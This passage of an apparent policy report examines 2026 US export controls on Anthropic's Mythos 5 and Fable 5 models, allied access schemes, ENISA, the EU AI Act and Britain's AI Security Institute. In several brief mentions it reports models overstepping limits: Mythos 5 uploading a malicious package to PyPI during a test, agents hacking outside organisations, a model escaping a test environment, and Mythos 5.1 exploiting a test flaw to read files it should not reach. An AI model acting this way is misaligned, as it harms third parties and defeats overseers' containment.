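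Congress also seems to have thought that the bureau lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled items, mainly to stop foreign adversaries from using cloud services to reach advanced American chips they cannot buy. The senators behind the matching bill said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access", in Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still pressing for it on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). This is good evidence against the order's legal basis but not proof, since Congress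 sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

The order's reach is a separate problem. Lutnick used a provision about military intelligence services in a short list of countries to require a licence worldwide, even for civilians in allied countries such as New Zealand. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave him some factual basis for worrying about those services, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent". Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software already widely available to the public, an argument the Harvard essay treats as plausible.

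Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also raised a procedural objection. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the two models as an emerging technology. Kessler partly answered this in July, testifying that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. That reasoning supports the use of section 744.22 better than the use of section 4817.

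Rozenshtein makes the most promising case for the order, which rests on the model's answers rather than the model itself. If Fable 5 writes working attack code, the code may itself be technology, because it is information someone needs to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. The user plainly receives the code, so the difficulty about release disappears. If the safeguards can't reliably stop such answers, the government can argue that the only safe course is to block all foreign access until Anthropic fixes the safeguards.

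This argument is serious, but it doesn't fit Lutnick's letter, which controlled the models and did not mention any class of answers. It also depends on the safeguards having been weak. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI, Commerce's own testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Commerce has not explained how his testimony fits with the finding Anthropic reported.

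A second defence relies on distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets a rival copy a model's abilities, then access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay replies that, under the same Regulations, giving a foreigner object code (the form of a program that computers run) is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that people wrote. Distillation is at least as laborious, so it is hard to see why it should be treated more strictly.

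There is also a practical case for a worldwide rule. A ban on Russian and Chinese users alone would barely slow down a Russian intelligence officer who wants Fable 5, because he would use a front company in a friendly country or somebody else's login. For a model on general sale, that is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the rule is too broad.

It works much less well when the user of Mythos 5 is an allied cyber agency that Anthropic has vetted. The United States already trusts those agencies with secret reports on how foreign hackers work. Lutnick could have exempted government bodies in the four partner countries in one sentence, and the risk of a leak to Beijing would hardly have changed. Nothing in the published parts of the letter suggests that anyone considered such an exemption.

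The objectors have the stronger legal argument. Commerce can probably control weights and may be able to control some dangerous answers, but it had little authority to treat every foreigner's use of a model as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model.

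### The order comes apart

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June without waiting for a legal answer, and its co-founder Tom Brown later negotiated with Lutnick. Amodei kept out of the way, which reduced the friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. A source told Reuters that the annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them among the 500 largest American companies. Fable 5 remained under export control, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

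The list avoided the nationality problem by basing access on a person's employer instead of their passport. The Canadian engineer in San Jose could now use Mythos 5 if her employer was on the list and chose to give it to her, but Canada's own cyber agency could not, because Anthropic described the approved users as a set of US organisations.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, writing that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

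Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised US agencies earlier access to important new models, staff to help them test, and computing power, but its announcement contained no similar offer to allied governments. The US government had set up a voluntary scheme in early June for seeing new models before their release.

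In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no test for when this would happen and gives nobody a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane is the law firm that sued the government over the order, so it is not neutral, but its criticism matches the passages it quotes.

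### A lawsuit without a ruling

The firm's client was Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada that had built its litigation software on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government enforcing the order while the case was pending.

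Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that Legion had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government control. This argument was unlikely to succeed because Commerce had not relied on the sanctions law.

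Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The court therefore did not rule on whether the order was legal or whether using a model is an export. Any later challenger could face the same problem, since an order that lasts two or three weeks can end before a court reaches the main question. Kessler seemed comfortable with that. He told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

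Allied governments did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. On 30 June, the day it stopped needing a licence to supply Glasswing's international partners, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on their access. From then on, an understanding between the company and US officials kept those partners from getting the model. Neither side has published the terms, and allies cannot challenge the understanding in court.

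## The search for a trusted partner scheme: the G7 proposal and the White House list

In June 2026 governments made two attempts to set a standing rule for access. European leaders raised a "trusted partner" scheme at the G7 summit, and the White House began designing a review of new models in which officials would help choose the first users. Allied governments still have no rule they can read, because the G7 talks turned into work on sharing information about risks and the White House did not publish the rules it finished in August.

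### What the Europeans asked for at Evian

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the European Union also takes part. Its 2026 summit opened in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after the export order against Anthropic. At the opening dinner, several delegates raised the order with Lutnick. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to three diplomatic sources quoted in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

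In public, European leaders asked for more than that. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at a lunch with Trump and the heads of the main AI companies that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for European citizens and companies to use the best models, The National reported. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology's potential "should be available for all countries". A short list of partners would provide much less than either leader asked for, but Washington might agree to one. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

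Diplomats also appealed to Washington's own interests, arguing that exchanging technology among trusted partners would stop China from catching up. This was probably not their best argument, because US officials had justified the ban by the danger of leaks, and every new partner is another place where a leak can happen. Von der Leyen made a better argument when she pointed out that European and American financial systems are connected. A flaw in a German bank's software can hurt American banks, and according to Rose and colleagues, no European bank had access to Mythos in mid-June.

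### A country or a company

One of the diplomats told Reuters that the partners "could be countries or companies". Nobody has said publicly which the negotiators preferred, and the two options would work very differently for a cyber agency.

If the trusted partner were a country, the United States would approve Britain once, and the British government would decide which ministries, hospitals and banks could use the model. This is roughly how the United States releases intelligence to its allies. This arrangement would require American officials to trust another government's vetting, and a quarrel between the two governments could cut off every British user at once.

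If the partners were companies, US officials would judge each organisation separately, as Lutnick did in his exemption letter of 26 June. A German carmaker could then have access to a model that Germany's cyber agency did not. US officials can also drop one organisation without starting a dispute with its government, which may be why they have favoured lists of organisations so far.

The Five Eyes governments seem the obvious candidates for approval as countries, since the United States already trusts them with secret reports. But the G7 was an awkward place to arrange it, because Australia and New Zealand are not members. A scheme limited to the G7 would have left them out while including France, Germany, Italy and Japan, which are third parties in intelligence matters.

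### What the leaders agreed, and what followed

The summit adopted nine statements, and none of those Macron listed at his closing press conference was about access to AI models (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). The leaders dealt with frontier models in one paragraph of the G7 statement on global growth. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The paragraph does not commit any country to giving another access to anything. The leaders' call elsewhere for all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" is about energy.

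iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* confirms that the leaders discussed the trusted partner scheme. Macron, who hosted the summit, said they had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finalise it in September. He also expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Bitter quotes a pledge by the leaders to share "impartial evaluations" of AI models as well. Such evaluations would help a government judge how dangerous a model is, but would not entitle it to use the model.

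The follow-up has mostly concerned risks:

- On 22 September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).
- In October the finance ministers met in Bangkok, and Japan's minister said afterwards that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. Officials gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).
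- On 20 October the digital ministers met online. The French chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and raised the option of a dedicated high-level group. The ministers did not decide to create one, as 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, reported from the Japanese government's account.
- On 9 November Canada published the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which opens by calling for advanced AI that is "widely available to all". This is an aim, and a much broader one than early access for a few vetted agencies.

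None of these reports describes a working access scheme, probably because Lutnick lifted the ban on 30 June. Most governments at Evian wanted Fable 5 back for their companies. Once they had it, the smaller number of agencies that wanted Mythos 5 lost their most vocal supporters.

### The executive order of 2 June

The American system began before the ban, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review of the models most capable in cyber operations.

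Under the order, officials develop a classified set of tests. The director of the NSA uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities exceed a threshold. The developer may then give the US government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can better secure critical infrastructure.

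An ally is therefore at best in the second group to receive a new model, after the US government. The order mentions neither allies nor foreign governments, so it is unclear whether an ally can be in that group at all. A separate section directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get suitable tools, including covered models, but these are all domestic users.

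The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later Commerce required a licence, but it relied on export law, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone. A company taking part in the voluntary review therefore had to remember that officials also had a compulsory power and had just used it.

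### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first company to go through something like this process. While officials were still building the framework, ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

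The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which adds that the criteria were unclear. Officials reportedly wanted US intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, a delay that would also apply to friendly governments.

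Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. OpenAI also said it did not want such previews to become standing practice, according to The Free Press Journal. On 7 July the company announced a general release for 9 July, after the White House reportedly cleared the launch (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

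Allied governments waited about two weeks, which did them little harm. A longer wait for a stronger model would do more, especially if the American companies using it in preview were finding flaws in software that allied ministries also run.

### Does the White House approve users?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official replied that the government gives no approvals and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

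The denial may be legally correct, since nothing in the June order requires a company to get approval. In practice, though, decisions about access did not rest entirely with the companies. OpenAI had just let the government vet a list of about 20 customers, and Altman's message to his staff used the word the White House rejected, or something very close to it. Anthropic also kept withholding Mythos 5 from its foreign partners after the licence requirement had ended.

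CNBC's source also said that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) also presents Gold Eagle as the means of control. The June order gives the clearinghouse the job of coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If the source was right, officials had also given Gold Eagle the power to choose who may use a model, which the order does not mention.

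### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration met the large technology companies on 4 August to discuss the framework, which was to exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Members of Congress were already attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Officials finalised the framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

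Large companies had read the review framework by then. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition from the left and right was asking for publication. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the "trusted partner" programme was highly sought after in corporate America, but that there was widespread confusion about it. A New Zealand ministry would have had little chance of working out how to join if American companies with offices in Washington could not.

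### How a foreign agency would get on the list

Suppose New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wants access to the next covered model while only trusted partners have it. For a model already in a company's programme, such as Mythos 5.2, the centre can apply to Anthropic under published rules. The steps below assume the framework is still unpublished, as it was in September.

1. The agency learns that the model exists and that the NSA has designated it. The order lets officials share test results with AI developers and researchers, but has no procedure for telling allies. The NSA could tell Wellington through intelligence channels if it chose to. *No public rule.*
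2. It finds out whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The order speaks of protecting critical infrastructure without saying whose. *No public rule.*
3. It applies. The order names no office that receives applications. The agency would probably ask the developer, and have its embassy ask ONCD. *No public rule.*
4. The developer checks the agency. Under Anthropic's rules for its existing programme, New Zealand's centre could expect extra scrutiny as part of an intelligence service. *Public for Anthropic's programme, but not for early access to a covered model.*
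5. US officials agree or object. Nobody has published the criteria, a deadline, or which official has the last word. *No public rule.*
6. The developer checks whether it needs an export licence. Anthropic has needed none for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 since 30 June. *Public rule, but officials can change it overnight.*
7. The agency gets access, and may later lose it. The developer's contract would say when the company can close the account. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the US government, and provides no notice or appeal for a partner that officials want removed. *No public rule for removal by the government.*

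The agency could do everything right and still not know whether it had been refused, or by whom, because the company can say it is waiting for the government, which can say that the company decides.

### Secrecy or published criteria

There are good reasons to keep part of this system secret. If the NSA published its tests, hostile governments would learn which abilities worry it most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Hackers could also use a public list of trusted partners to choose whose accounts to steal, and outsiders have already got into Mythos once.

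Letting officials decide case by case also has advantages. New models arrive every few weeks, and officials with this discretion don't have to rewrite a regulation each time. They can also grant Canada access without formally refusing another ally. A slow public process has drawbacks too. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in July that if Americans "bog ourselves down" with rules, the rest of the world will not follow them. He was reacting to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

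But these arguments mostly justify keeping the tests and the users' names secret. They don't explain why a government can't know whether it is eligible, where to apply or how long an answer should take. It is odd that the rules on access to a commercial product are harder to find than the rules on access to NSA reports. The United States already publishes its rules for sharing intelligence. Anyone can read ODNI's criteria for releasing secrets to foreign governments, while the secrets and most of the individual decisions stay hidden.

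Publication would also let others check whether officials treat similar applicants alike. The companies that helped shape the framework now know more about it than the governments and smaller firms it affects. An ally also can't tell whether officials have considered and refused its application or haven't read it.

The case for published criteria is therefore stronger, although allies might not like them. In September Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and the White House wanted American officials to review new models before British testers did (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A framework published that month might have given foreign governments access later. But an agency that knew it would wait 60 days could have budgeted for a contractor or another model in the meantime.

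## The European Union's cybersecurity agency: access for an ally outside the Five Eyes

The European Union began asking Anthropic for access to Mythos in April 2026, with no published criteria to work from. By September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a version to test, five months after the first American companies and Britain's AISI did. Meanwhile, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained a legal power to inspect AI models, but there is no public sign that it has used this power to get access to a model.

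### A civilian agency for 27 countries

ENISA is based in Greece and mostly gives advice. In July, ENISA (2026) published its view of frontier AI, with recommendations for national authorities, EU policymakers, service providers and network defenders. The agency also supports the Commission department in charge of digital policy, as Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It is not backed by an intelligence service, so its closest counterpart in the Five Eyes is America's CISA.

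None of the 27 countries that ENISA serves belongs to the Five Eyes. Britain was the only country in both groups until it left the EU in 2020. Some EU members, including Germany and Denmark, receive American intelligence as third parties, but through their own intelligence services.

ENISA is an unusually safe customer in one respect, because it has no unit that breaks into networks. Anthropic is cautious about military and intelligence users, who might use a model to attack other people's networks. But Anthropic chose its partners mainly for the importance of the code they maintain, and ENISA doesn't write the software that European banks and hospitals run. Giving ENISA access also wouldn't give it to the EU's 27 member governments, so Germany's cyber agency, for example, would need its own.

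### From April to September

The EU pushed for access from the launch in April, but for a long time did not get it. Anthropic repeatedly cited the danger of misuse, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA could not use the model in these weeks, while AISI was already testing it.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* welcomed the offer but pointed out that European regulators could see a frontier model only if its maker volunteered. In response to Anthropic's reluctance,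 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure it got Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend, eight weeks after Project Glasswing launched, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join the project, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). When Reuters (2026) asked about the report, the Commission said only that it welcomed "potential future access". An ENISA official said the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

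The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European staff used the model, according to the Financial Times report that heise summarises. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source who said the EU also had to set up a framework for secure access. The EU was therefore responsible for some of the delay.

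The US order of 12 June came during these talks. Accounts conflict on what ENISA lost. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) described the agency as cut off, while Euronews (2026) wrote on 7 July that it had "gained restricted access" through Glasswing. Both claimed more than EU officials had confirmed. Most likely, ENISA had an offer of access but had never logged in, so the order interrupted a negotiation.

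Virkkunen objected that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", China Daily (2026) reported. But the order can't account for most of the three-month wait, because it lasted only 18 days and did not cover Mythos Preview, the model Glasswing members were using when Anthropic made its offer. When the order ended, Anthropic still reserved Mythos 5 for approved US organisations, and the argument over the nature and scope of ENISA's access went on for months, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

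Regnier announced on 10 September that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", as reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment. The announcement came three months after the first Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 and about eleven weeks after the US government allowed American organisations to use it again.

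ENISA may use the model only for defence. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and Techzine cites an insider who said that AISI didn't either. The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which safeguards are switched on in ENISA's version. If all of them are on, the agency might learn more about Anthropic's filters than about the model. ENISA had a new reason to examine the model closely, because Anthropic had disclosed the day before that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, during a misconfigured test.

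By then ENISA also had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The Next Web contrasts ENISA's wait of about a week for Astra with its five-month wait for Mythos. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released Astra, whereas Mythos has never been on general sale. OpenAI's offer in May is better evidence that it was more willing than Anthropic to give ENISA access.

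### Did the Five Eyes come first?

Five Eyes membership does not appear to have decided who got Mythos. Of the United States' four partners in the group, only Britain demonstrably had early access, through AISI's existing testing agreement with Anthropic. No public report shows any Canadian, Australian or New Zealand agency using Mythos in April or May.

The June expansion is the best test because so many countries joined at once. The Free Press Journal lists Canada and Australia in the same batch as France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, and reports that NATO and ENISA also joined.

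South Korea is the strongest counterexample. It is an American treaty ally but only a third party in intelligence matters, yet its internet security agency, which does work comparable to ENISA's, was a confirmed partner. The reported Korean partners also included Samsung, SK Telecom and the chipmaker SK Hynix. Their inclusion fits Anthropic's stated interest in widely used products much better than it fits any theory about alliances.

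Japan and India are weaker evidence because the reports mention the countries but no government agency in either. Still, India isn't a treaty ally of the United States, so a strict alliance rule would have given Indian companies lower priority than New Zealand's.

Of NATO's 32 members, 23 are also in the EU and only three are in the Five Eyes, so its place on the June list can't be a reward for Five Eyes membership. NATO's inclusion also doesn't show that military allies came first, since ENISA was reportedly on the same list. NATO has not said when its staff began using the model, so it may have waited as well.

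The names of the partner organisations come mostly from a Financial Times report, and only a few partners have confirmed that they joined. The comparison also covers only publicly known access. If GCHQ were using Mythos alongside the NSA, neither agency would be likely to announce it, so the alliance might matter much more than the public evidence suggests.

In the public record, Five Eyes membership explains very little about who got access. The importance of an organisation's software explains the June list better, and AISI's skill as a tester explains Britain's head start. From 12 June onwards, the most important distinction was between Americans and everyone else. Lutnick's order treated Britain and the EU alike, and in September selected American organisations had Mythos 5.1 but AISI and ENISA reportedly did not.

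### Demanding access under the AI Act

The EU has a second route that doesn't depend on an invitation. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. Makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to things like public safety or health, including through cyberattacks.

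The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its powers. The Commission can request information about a model, request access to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a risk. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. Article 92 of the Act allows access for an evaluation through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

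In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about how they contain and test their models, after AI agents at both companies had hacked outside organisations. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

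Formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission insisted it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Next Web presented ENISA's access to Mythos 5 as an early example of the Act at work. That is doubtful. The Act gives its inspection powers to the Commission, not to ENISA, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The powers may have helped in the background, since access followed less than six weeks after they took effect, but the Commission has not said so. What ENISA received still differs in most respects from what the Commission could demand:

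| | Access granted by Anthropic | Access demanded under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | ENISA | The AI Office and any experts the Commission appoints |
| Purpose | Testing and defensive work | Checking the company's compliance and the model's systemic risks |
| If the company refuses | ENISA goes without | The Commission can fine the company or restrict the model |
| Who can stop it | Anthropic or the US government | The company only at the risk of penalties; the US government possibly, through export law |

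The AI Office could use its power to establish that Mythos is dangerous, but not to check the Greek tax authority's software for flaws. Europeans wanted Mythos for that kind of defensive work, and they still need Anthropic's consent to use it that way.

The heaviest penalty, forcing Fable off the European market, is awkward for the Commission to threaten because it would do to European companies what Lutnick did to them in June. A fine is a more credible threat, but the AI Office must first build a case, and The Next Web reports that the office began enforcement with a team of 36.

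### What the Act may not reach

The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market. In September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had not offered the model to anyone else in any form, it could have told the Commission that there was nothing in Europe to inspect. A company worried about inspection can therefore keep its best model out of Europe, and European agencies would then have neither the model nor the right to examine it.

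The Commission could argue that the Act covers Mythos 5 because Europeans can buy Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, and the Act regulates models whatever the company calls the product. That argument looks fairly strong, but nobody has tested it. Even if it succeeded, Anthropic might offer inspectors only the version with Fable's safeguards. The argument would not apply to a model that a company has never sold under any name, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers models that a company uses only for its own work.

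Testing before release is even harder for the Commission. The Act exempts research, and the hacking incidents at both companies happened during tests, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the law does not cover such escapes, the Commission has no power to demand a model in the weeks before its release, when an early warning would be most useful to a cyber agency.

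American export law could also block access. If the US Commerce Department repeated its order of 12 June, Anthropic could face a European demand for access that it could not meet without an American licence. The Commission could then fine the company for refusing.

The Commission's July plan prepares for such a case. In it, the Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets advanced models, and promises a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 with criteria for giving European organisations access. The Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a company or foreign government withdraws a model. But the plan has no legal force, as The Record notes, and the Blueprint will place no new obligations on AI companies.

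ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also due to set up a secure platform for testing how well AI models defend networks. The platform won't supply the models, although ENISA (2026) had warned that smaller firms may need help getting the latest ones. Participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so a Polish ministry without a Mythos account would still have to ask Anthropic for one.

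## Britain's AI Security Institute: early access withheld and restored

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting AISI test it first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. The White House dropped the request in October, and AISI then tested Mythos 5.2. AISI had better early access than any other allied body is known to have had, but a White House request was apparently enough to interrupt it.

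### Access by invitation

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023, and leading companies have voluntarily let it test models before release ever since. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power.

Companies also benefit from giving AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. A company can also tell customers and legislators that a government has examined its product.

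At its most extensive, this access let the AI Security Institute test pre-release snapshots (versions saved before launch) of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also measured how well Mythos Preview could carry out simulated cyberattacks. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides which version of a model testers get and when.

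American testing is voluntary in form too. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic first made agreements with the US government in 2024 and have since updated them, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed by May 2026. But if a company refuses, the Commerce Department can use export law, as it did in June, while AISI can only repeat its request.

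### Mythos 5.1 goes out without a British test

The Financial Times broke the story about a week after the release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before releasing a model. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that, according to the newspaper, Anthropic had given similar American organisations access.

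Anthropic had not stopped all outside testing. The system card for Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanies the model, describes how an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra that same week. Jones reports that OpenAI rates Astra's cyber abilities as "critical", so AISI could examine one of the two most dangerous new models but not the other.

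The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which did not answer the question. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Some in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Stan reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. This is the clearest evidence, because he is a named official who was in a position to know.

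### The request from the White House

Politico published its report on 24 September, two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. Politico attributed the request to ONCD. A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

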